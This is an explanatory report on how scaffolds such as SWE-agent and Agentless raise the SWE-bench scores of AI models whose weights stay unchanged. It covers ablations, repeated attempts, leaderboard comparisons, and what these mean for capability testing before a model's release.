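# How Scaffolds Raise the Scores of Unchanged AI Models on Software Engineering and AI Research Tasks

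## Scaffolds, unchanged models and the tests that measure them

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or look back at its earlier work. A scaffold is the software around the model that makes these things possible. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and controls how much of the earlier work goes into the next request. Many papers from 2026 call it a "harness". A model and its scaffold together make an agent, and nearly every published score on programming or AI research tasks measures the two together.

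Better scaffolds complicate safety testing. Developers test a model around the time of release, partly to learn whether it is near a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, then stay fixed, but programmers inside and outside the company keep writing better scaffolds for it. A year later, the same model may complete tasks that it failed in the release test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concludes that, because outsiders keep improving scaffolds, developers should repeat their tests before, during and after training. It remains unclear how much and how quickly later scaffolds raise the scores of unchanged models, and whether these gains could take a released model past a threshold for autonomy or self-improvement that it had not reached when its developer tested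 it.

### One task, from bug report to grade

Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which turns resolved issues from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, into a test for language models. An issue is usually a bug report or a feature request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change.

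One of the tasks concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo working on this task in the scaffold of the same name. Pylint can warn about comments that programmers have marked with tags such as TODO, and users can supply their own list of tags. According to the issue, pylint ignored any tag made only of punctuation, so when given the tags "YES" and "???", it flagged only "YES".

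The scaffold first gave the model a long prompt that described the setting and each available command, showed a demonstration from another task, and presented the issue. The prompt also included tips that the researchers had written after reading failed runs. The model had to answer with one passage of reasoning and exactly one command. The scaffold ran the command, added the output, the name of the open file and the current directory to the record, and called the model again. It repeated these steps until the model submitted its work.

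This run took thirteen commands. The model created a small file with the two comments from the issue, ran pylint on it and got only one warning, which reproduced the bug. It then searched the code for "--notes", but the search failed twice because the underlying tool read the two dashes as an option. Without the dashes, the search returned 24 matches in eleven files, nine of them in `misc.py`. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, so the model had to scroll to the code where pylint builds a search pattern ending in `\b`. This symbol matches only where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character, so it can't match between "???" and the colon after it. The model replaced it with `(?=\W|$)`, which matches before any character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, and also at the end of the text. Pylint then gave both warnings, and the model deleted its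 test file and submitted the fix.

SWE-agent also does some work that does not appear in that story. It checks the syntax of every edit and discards edits that would break the file. To keep the record short, it shrinks all but the last five outputs to one line each. When a command prints nothing, it sends the model a sentence confirming that the command ran, because Yang and colleagues had noticed that the model ran needless commands when it got no output. It also stops a run that has cost more than $4 and submits whatever edits exist by then.

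The grade depends only on the final patch, not on any of these steps. The grading program of Jimenez and colleagues restores the code to its state before the human programmer's fix, installs it, adds the tests that came with that fix, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check that the patch has not broken something else. The patch gets credit only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure.

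The agent gets neither list. In a simple example OpenAI gives from the algebra library sympy, the issue reports that a function crashes on the expression "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden fail-to-pass test runs the function on the same expression and checks the answer.

The model's pylint patch passed the tests but differed from the human patch, which accepts only a colon, white space or the end of the text after a tag. Yang and colleagues point out that the model's looser pattern may have side effects that the tests do not catch. SWE-bench counts an issue as "resolved" when the listed tests pass, which is a slightly weaker standard than a correct fix.

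### SWE-bench, Lite and Verified

The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in twelve popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted and that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The median task has an issue of 140 words and a codebase of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The human fix typically changes about 15 lines in one function, and one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests check it. The edit is small but hard to locate, which is one reason search and viewing tools can matter so much. The main score, the resolve rate, is the percentage of tasks for which the submitted patch passes the tests.

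SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks from eleven of SWE-bench's twelve repositories. Its tasks are self-contained bug fixes, chosen to make test runs cheaper and less difficult for early systems.

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset meant to exclude unfair or impossible tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team suspected that many of the original tasks had these problems, so they had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each task. They removed a task if any of its three reviewers raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of those screened. GPT-4o, running in the scaffold Agentless, resolved 16% of the full benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. The model and scaffold were the same, so a higher score on a different subset can easily be mistaken for progress.

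The screeners also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. They put 196 of the Verified tasks at under fifteen minutes and only 45 at over an hour. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that only three tasks were estimated at more than four hours and that nearly half of the set comes from a single project, the web framework Django. The time estimates may be too low. Engineers recruited by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the "under fifteen minutes" tasks, though four tasks are a small sample. Either way, a high score on Verified is better evidence of the ability to make small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects than of the ability to do long autonomous work. The faulty tests and the models' likely exposure to these repositories during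 training weaken the evidence further.

### What can raise a score while the weights stay fixed

Even the first SWE-bench results depended on a scaffold, though a very simple one. A keyword search picked some files, the program pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote a patch in one attempt without running any code. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of tasks this way. When Jimenez and colleagues instead supplied the files that the human programmer had edited, the figure rose to 4.8%, and when they cut those files down to the lines around the edit, it reached 5.9%. A scaffold couldn't select text this way in a fair test, because that requires knowing the answer, but the result shows that the same model can score three times as high when it is given better-chosen text.

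Later scaffolds raise scores in several ways. One is a better interface, meaning the commands the model can use and the form in which it receives results. SWE-agent, for example, provides a file viewer and a guarded edit command. By contrast, mini-SWE-agent offers only a Bash shell, the ordinary Linux command line. In its default view of Verified, the public SWE-bench leaderboard now runs every model in this same environment so that differences between entries come from the models.

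Another route is a fixed workflow. In Agentless, the software takes the model through finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair, and the model never chooses its next step. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training software engineering agents, treats the use of a fixed workflow as a design choice largely independent of the interface. A scaffold can also combine a fixed structure with the model's own choices. RepairAgent, for example, lets the model choose its actions but restricts which tools it can use at each stage.

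A developer can also keep the same design and use more computing power, on longer runs or on several runs of the same task. Budgets vary widely. Yang and colleagues stopped at $4 a task, while the research institute Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) per task, plus 20 million reread from a cache, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. When there are several attempts, a better selector can also raise the score. The selector is whatever picks one attempt to submit without seeing the hidden tests.

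In practice, these changes often happen together. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time, reran key models, and reported that performance improved significantly. This is good evidence that the old set-up understated the models' abilities, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scaffold, the larger token budget or the repaired environments.

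Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, is a different case because it changes the model's weights. Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned the open model CodeLlama, because it could not follow their instructions and typically returned placeholder text. They trained it on issues and fixes from 37 other repositories and named the result SWE-Llama. It is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from skill the training added and how much from skill the original weights already held. Anyone with ordinary access to a model can write a scaffold for it, but fine-tuning requires the weights or a service through which the developer allows it.

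Here, "unchanged model" means that the weights are the same in both conditions of a comparison. Models with the same product name can have different weights. The SWE-bench paper tested gpt-4-32k-0613, and the SWE-agent paper tested gpt-4-1106-preview. People refer to both as GPT-4, but a comparison between them would involve different models as well as different scaffolds.

### Repeated attempts and the problem of choosing

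Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same task can end differently. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo six times on all of Lite and found that the average changed little, while individual tasks often switched between resolved and unresolved. A model that can fix a bug may therefore fail to fix it in a given run.

Pass@1 is the success rate with a single attempt at each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which a researcher can calculate afterwards using the answers. Best-of-k is the procedure of making k attempts and keeping the one with the highest score, so whoever carries it out needs to know the scores.

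Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the pylint task and only the second patch would pass. Pass@3 counts this as a success, but a user would not know which of the three patches works. A scaffold that may submit only one patch gets credit only if its selector picks the second. Choosing at random gives the pass@1 rate on average, a perfect selector would reach pass@k, and a useful one scores between the two. How quickly pass@k rises with more attempts depends on arithmetic and on how varied the attempts are.

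On some AI research tasks, picking the best attempt is easy. If the task is to make a training program run faster, the scaffold can time each version and keep the fastest, so anyone can get the best-of-k result by running k attempts. This works only if the score the scaffold sees is the one used for grading. If the agent tunes its work on a small sample but is graded on data it never sees, the scaffold again can't be sure which attempt is best.

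SWE-bench hides the tests that decide whether a patch passes, so a selector has to use substitutes: the older tests already in the repository, a script like the one that reproduced the pylint bug, or a second model that rates the patches. How well these work depends on the task. Rerunning the script was a sensible way to judge patches for the pylint bug. None of the substitutes would have helped with a task OpenAI describes from the machine learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a setting has no effect, but the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words that the maintainers chose in a discussion the agent could not see. One of a hundred attempts could conceivably include the right wording, but a selector would have no reason to prefer it.

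Brand and Denain note that scaffolds which choose among several attempts score better at a higher cost. They recommend watching pass@1, the single-attempt score, because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience. This is sound advice for choosing a tool, but a developer asking what determined users might do with a released model has reason to look at the multiple-attempt score as well, since some users will pay for many attempts if they can recognise a successful one.

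## How SWE-agent and Agentless work, and what their own tests found

SWE-agent and Agentless, two scaffolds from 2024, take nearly opposite approaches to SWE-bench. SWE-agent leaves every decision to the model and gives it commands designed around its weaknesses, while Agentless runs a fixed workflow. Both teams also ran ablations, tests that remove or replace parts of a scaffold while keeping the model the same. The results give fairly direct evidence about which parts raise a score.

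### The commands SWE-agent gives the model

Yang and colleagues treated the language model as a new kind of computer user. A person can skim past irrelevant output, but a model has to process every line it receives, which costs money and can distract it. So they built what they call an agent-computer interface, a small set of simple commands on top of the Linux shell. Each command does a fairly large piece of work and returns a short reply. The model can still use ordinary shell commands.

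Three commands handle searching. `find_file` looks for file names, `search_dir` looks for text anywhere in a folder, and `search_file` looks for text in a single file. `search_dir` returns only the names of the matching files and the number of matches in each, so the model picks a file before it sees any lines. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none of them and prompts the model to write a more specific query. This can require an extra request, but it stops a common word from filling the record with useless lines.

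The file viewer shows up to 100 lines of a file at a time, numbers each one, and shows how many lines come before and after. To use the edit command, the model gives the numbers of the first and last lines to replace, along with the new text. The viewer then automatically shows the changed passage. In a plain shell, the model would have to rewrite the whole file or use a tool such as `sed`, which is awkward for changes of several lines and prints nothing when it succeeds.

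SWE-agent checks edits with a linter, a program that examines code without running it. The linter catches broken syntax, bad indentation, duplicate arguments and undefined names. After rejecting an edit, the scaffold shows the model the error, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. When Yang and colleagues removed the rejected version from this message, the model more often sent the same faulty command again.

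The linter can also hinder the model. In one run on the solar energy library pvlib, the model dropped an argument from a function's definition, and the linter rejected the edit because code further down still used it. Removing the argument required changing the later lines first, because the function was too long to fit in the viewer.

The scaffold collapses all but the last five outputs, which saves space and removes old views of files that the model has since changed. It also deletes most traces of badly formatted replies once the model has produced a valid one, so the record contains mainly examples of correct behaviour.

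### From 2.67% to 18% on Lite

GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of SWE-bench Lite (8 of 300 tasks) with the keyword retrieval method from the original SWE-bench paper, 11.0% (33 tasks) with a plain Linux shell, and 18.0% (54 tasks) with SWE-agent. More than half of the gain therefore came from letting the model work in a loop, and SWE-agent's special commands added the last seven points.

Some of the first jump may have come from formatting. Under the retrieval method, the model has to write the patch file itself, and a patch with a formatting mistake is useless. Jimenez and colleagues report that only 29.67% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches on Lite could be applied to the code. Of those 89 patches, 8 (9%) resolved the task. The shell and SWE-agent avoid this problem because the model edits the files directly and software generates the patch from the result. The 9% isn't a fair estimate of what the model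 would have scored with perfect formatting, because the tasks with valid patches may have been easier. Still, it suggests that a good part of the rise to 11.0% could have come from eliminating formatting errors, and the rest from letting the model look around and run code.

The SWE-agent paper also gives a larger figure for the gain over a shell, 10.7 percentage points, but this compares SWE-agent with a demonstration in its prompt (18.0% resolved) to the shell agent without one (7.33%). When both agents have a demonstration, the shell agent resolves 11.0% and the gap is 7.0 points. When neither has one, SWE-agent resolves 16.3% and the gap is 9.0 points. Either of these gaps is a better estimate of what the interface adds. The demonstration helped the shell agent more than it helped SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues think it mainly teaches the model to issue properly formatted commands.

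Yang and colleagues developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, but it also worked with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 4.33% with retrieval and 13.0% with SWE-agent. They report no plain-shell score for Claude, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the special commands.

These results show that a weak scaffold can badly understate a model's ability. The tests used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. A tester using the retrieval method when that version was released would have recorded a score of under 3%. About six months later, when the SWE-agent paper appeared in May 2024, the same weights scored nearly seven times as high. A tester using a plain shell with a demonstration would have come much closer to that score.

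The higher-scoring systems cost more to run. On Lite, Yang and colleagues report an average cost per task of $0.13 for retrieval, $1.46 for the shell agent and $1.67 for SWE-agent. These averages cover only the tasks that each system resolved. Failed runs cost more, so the average cost of attempting a task is higher than these figures. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent's successful runs had a median cost of $1.21 and took 12 steps, while its unsuccessful runs averaged $2.52 and 21 steps.

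### What happened when parts of SWE-agent were missing

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite again.

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolve rate | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 18.0% | 54 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | 45 |
| Full history of outputs | 15.0% | 45 |
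| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 |
| Iterative search | 12.0% | 36 |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 31 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent resolved slightly fewer tasks than the plain shell agent, even though it still had the other commands. The run records also suggest that editing was important. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after a single rejection. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the unresolved Lite runs by cause, it attributed 23.4% to a string of failed edits and about half to patches that were wrong or too narrow, which a better editor would not necessarily fix.

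The most surprising result is that the model did worse with iterative search than with no search commands at all. Like search in editors such as Vim and VSCode, this tool shows one match at a time, with its surrounding lines and a command to move to the next. The model tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. A new tool can therefore lower a model's score even if a similar tool works well for people.

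Too much text also hurt the agent's performance. It did worse when it saw whole files instead of 100 lines, and when it saw its full history instead of five recent outputs. Jimenez and colleagues had found something similar with Claude 2. When they raised the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the share of the right files that were included in the prompt rose from about 30% to 51%, but the resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

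The parts of the interface depend on each other, so the drops in the table can't be read as each part's separate contribution. The edit command, for example, is harder to use without a viewer that supplies manageable passages with line numbers. Removing the edit command lowered the score by 7.7 points, removing the search commands by 2.3, showing whole files by 5.3 and keeping the full history by 3.0. These drops total 18.3 points, but the whole interface beat the shell by only 7.0.

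Six runs of the full scaffold resolved between 17.33% and 18.67% of Lite, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, so chance explains little of a loss of six or seven points. The loss of five tasks without a demonstration is less certain, since the ablations appear to be single runs. The reruns also don't measure how the result would change with a different set of tasks. With only 300 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives an 18% resolve rate a standard error of about 2.2 points, although comparing two versions on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty.

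Yang and colleagues suspected that a bigger budget would not help much, because 93% of the successful runs on the full benchmark finished before reaching the $4 limit, compared with 69% of all runs. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because they did not rerun the stopped tasks with a bigger budget.

At least one of the six SWE-agent runs on Lite resolved 98 of the tasks (32.67%), compared with about 54 in a typical run. SWE-agent could not turn this into a higher score because it makes only one attempt at each task and has no way to choose among several.

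### How Agentless finds, repairs and checks

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a loop was necessary. They argued that a model with many actions to choose from is easily confused, that tools are hard to design well, and that models are poor at noticing their own mistakes. For example, if an agent writes a faulty script to reproduce a bug, every later decision may rest on it. They therefore had the model answer only narrow questions and used ordinary code to set the order of work. They published an original and a revised version of the scaffold, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The steps below are from the revised version.

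To find the faulty code, the model first reads the issue and a list of the project's files and folders, then names the most suspicious files. A separate method adds candidates by comparing the issue with the code using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers. Next, the model sees a skeleton of each file, which shows the headers of its classes and functions without the code inside. It chooses the parts worth reading, gets their full code, and picks the exact places to edit. These steps shrink the material from about 3,400 lines to 700 and then to around 200.

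The software prompts the model for four separate sets of edit locations, then for ten patches from each set, 40 in all. For each patch, the model quotes the old code and writes its replacement. The software finds the quoted passage and makes the swap, so the model doesn't have to count lines or write a patch file. GPT-4 Turbo often failed at writing patch files under the retrieval method.

Agentless then has to pick one patch without seeing the hidden tests. It first runs the repository's existing tests, known as regression tests, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It also asks the model to write reproduction tests based on the issue. A good reproduction test prints "Issue reproduced" on the original code and "Issue resolved" once the bug is fixed. Agentless runs each reproduction test on the original code and rejects any that don't print "Issue reproduced". It can't check whether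 a test would print "Issue resolved" on fixed code, because it has no correct patch to run the test on.

The last step is a vote. The software ignores differences in spacing and comments, counts how many of the remaining patches are identical, and submits the most common one. This works if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

### What Agentless gained from choosing better

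The revised version resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32.0%, at an average cost of $0.70 a task. About 15 cents of that went to finding the code, 29 cents to writing the patches and most of the rest to checking them.

In their ablations, Xia and colleagues found that adding tests to voting resolved many more tasks. Voting alone resolved 77 tasks. Adding the regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests as well raised it to 96. The model and the method of writing patches stayed the same. The regression tests cost about a cent a task, while the reproduction tests cost 25 cents because the model had to write them.

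At least one of the 40 patches was correct on 126 tasks, or 42.0%. A perfect selector would therefore have resolved another 30 tasks with the same patches. Generating more than about 40 patches brought little benefit, partly because one late correct patch can't outvote a wrong patch that the model has already written many times.

Most of the improvement between the two versions of Agentless seems to have come from recognising correct patches that the model could already write. The original version wrote 42 patches per task and chose among them with regression tests and a vote, but it had no reproduction tests. It resolved 82 tasks (27.33%) at $0.34 each, and wrote at least one correct patch for 123. The revised version wrote a correct patch for only three more tasks but resolved 14 more. Xia and colleagues also changed the search for faulty code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect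 of selection, but it fits the ablation.

When the model wrote one candidate reproduction test per issue, only 100 of the 300 issues ended up with a test that showed the bug, and the scaffold resolved 90 tasks. With 40 candidates per issue, many more issues had such a test, and the scaffold resolved 96 tasks. But the number of tests that also accepted the human programmer's fix grew little after the first five candidates. Xia and colleagues blame vague issues, which may not contain enough information for anyone to write a correct test.

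The model again did better with less text when Agentless had it search for the code to change. Given skeletons, the model found all the places changed in the human fix on 58.3% of tasks, at a cost of 2 cents. Given complete files, it did so on 53.7%, at a cost of 15 cents.

Generating patches from separate sets of edit locations also helped. Xia and colleagues tried merging the four sets into one, which contained all the right places on 56.3% of tasks, compared with 48% to 50% for the separate sets. Yet the merged set led to only 85 resolved tasks, while ten patches from each separate set led to 96. A single set of locations without any sampling led to 88. Different starting points apparently gave the model more chances to approach a problem in the right way, which the selector could then use.

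### Better tools or no loop at all

The gap between SWE-agent's 18.0% and Agentless's 32.0% reflects more than the choice between a free agent and a fixed workflow. The models also differ, and SWE-agent makes a single attempt while Agentless chooses from 40 patches. The difference in models seems to matter little here, because Xia and colleagues list SWE-agent with GPT-4o at 18.33%. The number of attempts matters more. With a single patch and no selection, the original Agentless resolved 23.33% of Lite at $0.11 a task. This suggests that the fixed workflow leads by about five points when each system gets one try, and that selection accounts for much of the rest of the gap.

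Agentless was also cheaper. Xia and colleagues list SWE-agent with GPT-4 at $2.51 a task, well above the average that Yang and colleagues gave for successful runs. Prices differ between models, so token counts are a better comparison. SWE-agent used about 245,000 tokens per task, and the original Agentless used about 42,000. An agent in a loop sends much of its history back to the model at every step, while Agentless sends a series of short, separate prompts.

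Agentless's fixed workflow doesn't let it go back to searching once it has started writing patches, whereas an agent can run a program, discover that its first guess was wrong and look elsewhere. Lite suits the fixed workflow because the human fix always changes a single file. Agentless did about as well as the leading commercial agents when the issue gave some clue to the bug's location, but it fell behind them when the issue gave none. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agents' more sophisticated search tools. Being unable to return to the search would probably matter much more in a task that takes days and depends on the results of earlier experiments than in a small bug fix.

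SWE-agent and Agentless make up for many of the same weaknesses in the model. Both limit how much code it reads at once, and neither requires it to write a patch file. Both also use ordinary programs to catch some of its mistakes: SWE-agent uses a linter, and Agentless uses tests. These aids were valuable for models from 2023 and 2024, which handled long texts poorly and often made faulty edits. A model without those weaknesses would have less to gain from them, which later experiments with the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent help to test. Choosing among several attempts, however, can help any model that succeeds only some of the time.

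### What an author's own ablation can show

An ablation changes part of a scaffold and keeps the rest of it, the model's weights and the tasks fixed. If removing the edit command lowers the score by several points, the command was almost certainly helping that model on those tasks. A comparison between two teams' scaffolds can't support such a specific conclusion, because the scaffolds differ in dozens of details.

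However, Yang and colleagues had fitted the prompt, tips and settings to the full interface, including the part they removed. They based the tips on failed runs and tried combinations of window size, history and temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. A team that never had an edit command might have found another way to make edits reliable, and its agent could have done better than 10.3%. Ablations of a finished design therefore tend to exaggerate how much each part is needed. The same concern applies to the plain shell agent, because the paper describes this kind of tuning only for SWE-agent.

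A further problem is that Yang and colleagues tuned SWE-agent on practice tasks from SWE-bench's development set, using 37 of them to choose the settings. With the same commands, GPT-4 Turbo's average on those 37 tasks ranged from 8.7% to 15.1% depending on the settings. The development set is separate from the test tasks, which protects against the crudest kind of overfitting, in which a scaffold is fitted to quirks of the test tasks. Some of the choices also held up on new tasks. Collapsing old outputs beat keeping the full history by one percentage point on the development tasks and by three on SWE-bench Lite.

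But the development tasks come from the same benchmark as the test tasks and were built in the same way. A tip such as "start by reproducing the bug" is good advice for resolving GitHub issues but may be useless for designing an experiment. The result shows that the scaffold works on new examples of a familiar task, and is weaker evidence that it would work on unfamiliar tasks.

Xia and colleagues describe no separate development set. They compared settings on the 300 Lite tasks and reported their main score on the same tasks. Picking the best of several settings favours one that got lucky, so the 32.0% may be slightly too high. A gain from 81 tasks to 96 is probably too large to be luck alone, but the tables give one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Agentless with GPT-4o also resolved 38.8% of Verified tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, although the two benchmarks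 draw on the same Python projects.

These gains are relevant to a released model despite the tuning, because its users can tune a scaffold in the same way if they have practice tasks that resemble the real ones and an easy, reliable way to grade them. Software repair has plenty of both. An AI research project that takes weeks and has no automatic grading offers far fewer chances to practise, so a gain as large as the one on Lite may be much harder to reproduce there.

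## Leaderboard scores of one model under many scaffolds

An ablation tests one team's design choices on its own agent. The public SWE-bench leaderboards allow broader comparisons, because any team can submit results and many teams have built scaffolds around the same few models. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 79 entries on Lite and 133 on Verified by 18 September 2025. Grouping such entries by model gives a rough history of the scores teams achieved with each model after its release. These comparisons need more care than ablations because nobody held the other conditions fixed.

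### Same-model scores and their dates

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects public Verified scores by model and scaffold. Some builders also published their own accounts. Anthropic described a scaffold with two tools, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab described a system called CodeMonkeys. The makers of the open-source agent OpenHands published two posts, *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024) and *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025). The figures for xAI's Grok 4 are secondhand, from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

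The table groups the scores by model version. The GPT-4 Turbo scores are on Lite and the rest are on Verified.

| Model version and release | Scaffold | Score | Date of score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Keyword retrieval | 2.7% | By May 2024 | OpenAI |
| | CodeR | 28.3% | By August 2024 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | SWE-agent | 23.2% | Mid-2024 | Guo and colleagues |
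| | Agentless, original | 33.2% | August 2024 | OpenAI |
| | Agentless, revised | 38.8% | October 2024 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Anthropic's two tools | 49.0% | At release | Anthropic |
| | OpenHands | 53.0% | 1 November 2024 | Neubig and Wang |
| | CodeMonkeys, many attempts | 57.4% | January 2025 | Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic's simple scaffold | 62.3% | At release | Brand and Denain |
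| | Anthropic's custom scaffold, many attempts | 70.2% | At release | Brand and Denain |
| | OpenHands, one attempt | 60.6% | April 2025 | Wang |
| | OpenHands, five attempts | 66.4% | April 2025 | Wang |
| | mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | July 2025 or later | Guo and colleagues |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | SWE-agent | 58.6% | After release | Zhang and colleagues |
| | xAI's own scaffold | 72–75% | At release | Zhang and colleagues |

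GPT-4 Turbo's score rose more than tenfold within nine months of release, from the retrieval test to CodeR, which divides the work among several agents with different roles. Both used the November 2023 version of the model. Much of the gap comes from the weakness of the retrieval method. CodeR scored only about ten points higher than the 18.0% that Yang and colleagues got from SWE-agent.

GPT-4o scored ten points higher with the original Agentless than with SWE-agent, and another 5.6 points higher with the revised version about five months after its release. Part of the 5.6-point gain may come from the test conditions. OpenAI ran each scaffold once, with default or documented settings, and warned that its results could differ from the official leaderboard.

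Scaffold design made surprisingly little difference to the scores of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues list scores of 49.0% with Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, 50.8% with Agentless, 51.8% with AutoCodeRover, 53.0% with OpenHands and 53.6% with PatchPilot. The scores lie within 4.6 points of each other, even though the scaffolds range from a loop in which the model freely uses a shell and an editor to a fixed workflow.

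The larger gains came from spending more on each task. CodeMonkeys spent about $4.60 a task writing and testing many patches, and at least one patch was correct on 69.8% of tasks. Its selector picked a correct patch on 57.4% of tasks, which was its score. The start-up CodeStory reached 62.2% in December 2024, also by running many attempts.

Anthropic itself published a high score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day of release. Its custom scaffold made several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests, and used a scoring model to pick one of the rest. Two months later, OpenHands with five attempts still scored lower.

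Grok 4's 58.6% comes from Vals AI, an independent testing company. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap of at least 13 points to the tools, context handling and run monitoring in xAI's scaffold. A comparison of two finished systems can't separate the effects of these features from those of extra attempts or different model settings. xAI's own score was higher, so an outside tester relying on SWE-agent would have underestimated what the model could already do.

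The dates suggest that outsiders can raise a model's score quickly. OpenHands beat Anthropic's score for the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet within ten days, and over the next few months multiple-attempt systems extended the lead to between 8 and 13 points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no outside score in the table beat Anthropic's best, probably because Anthropic had already tried the method outsiders would have used.

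Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the scores for each cover only a short period because teams that want to top a leaderboard move to the newest model. Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 after three months. The scores therefore give little evidence of what two years of work on a single model could achieve.

### Changes that look like scaffold gains

Guo and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet as ranging from 33.6% with SWE-agent to 53.6% with PatchPilot, a gap of 20 points. But the 33.6% belongs to the version Anthropic released in June 2024, and Anthropic kept the name when it released new weights in October. Anthropic also ran the June version in its own two-tool scaffold, where it scored about 33%, almost the same as with SWE-agent. The new weights scored about 16 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold.

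The same problem affects other groups in Guo and colleagues' collection. The range for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5" combines scores from two models, and the GPT-5 group includes an 80.0% score from GPT-5.2. Guo and colleagues disclose these differences in their notes and call the table a synthesis of public evidence, not a controlled experiment.

A model's score can also change with its settings, even when the weights and scaffold stay the same. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it answers, and 74.4% with a medium amount of reasoning.

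A change of tasks can be just as misleading. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% when OpenAI switched to the cleaned Verified subset. Developers also make smaller changes by leaving out tasks that won't run on their computers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477.

This explains why sources disagree about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with the simple scaffold. Guo and colleagues give 63.7%, and Brand and Denain give 62.3%. The first figure is a share of the 489 tasks, or about 311 successes. If the missing eleven tasks count as failures, that is 62.3% of the full 500. Anthropic's 70.2% is also a share of the 489 tasks, so the gain from many attempts on the same tasks is about 6.5 points, rather than the 7.9 that Brand and Denain's figures imply.

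Dropping tasks usually affects a comparison less when the tester removes them from both sides. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its own runs, and calculates that excluding them from the public leaderboard too would change GPT-5 Mini's score there from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Devin and other commercial entries

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a commercial agent it presented as an AI software engineer. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of the full SWE-bench. The best earlier result without help finding the right files was Claude 2's 1.96%. Cognition did not name the model behind Devin, so outsiders could not tell how much of the rise came from better scaffolding and how much from newer weights.

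SWE-agent, an open system, scored 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo in the same month, according to the news list on the SWE-bench site. This score and Devin's come from different sets of tasks, but they are close enough to suggest that a publicly available model in a fairly simple scaffold could account for most of Devin's result.

Many later commercial entries also lack detail. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) points out that submitters need not disclose how they got their results. This lets companies take part without revealing their methods, but it makes the entries hard to use as evidence about scaffolds. Companies working without academic partners submitted 74 of the 133 Verified entries that Martinez and Franch later counted, including the highest, at 76.8%. Only 32% of the entries from large publicly traded companies involved open-source systems.

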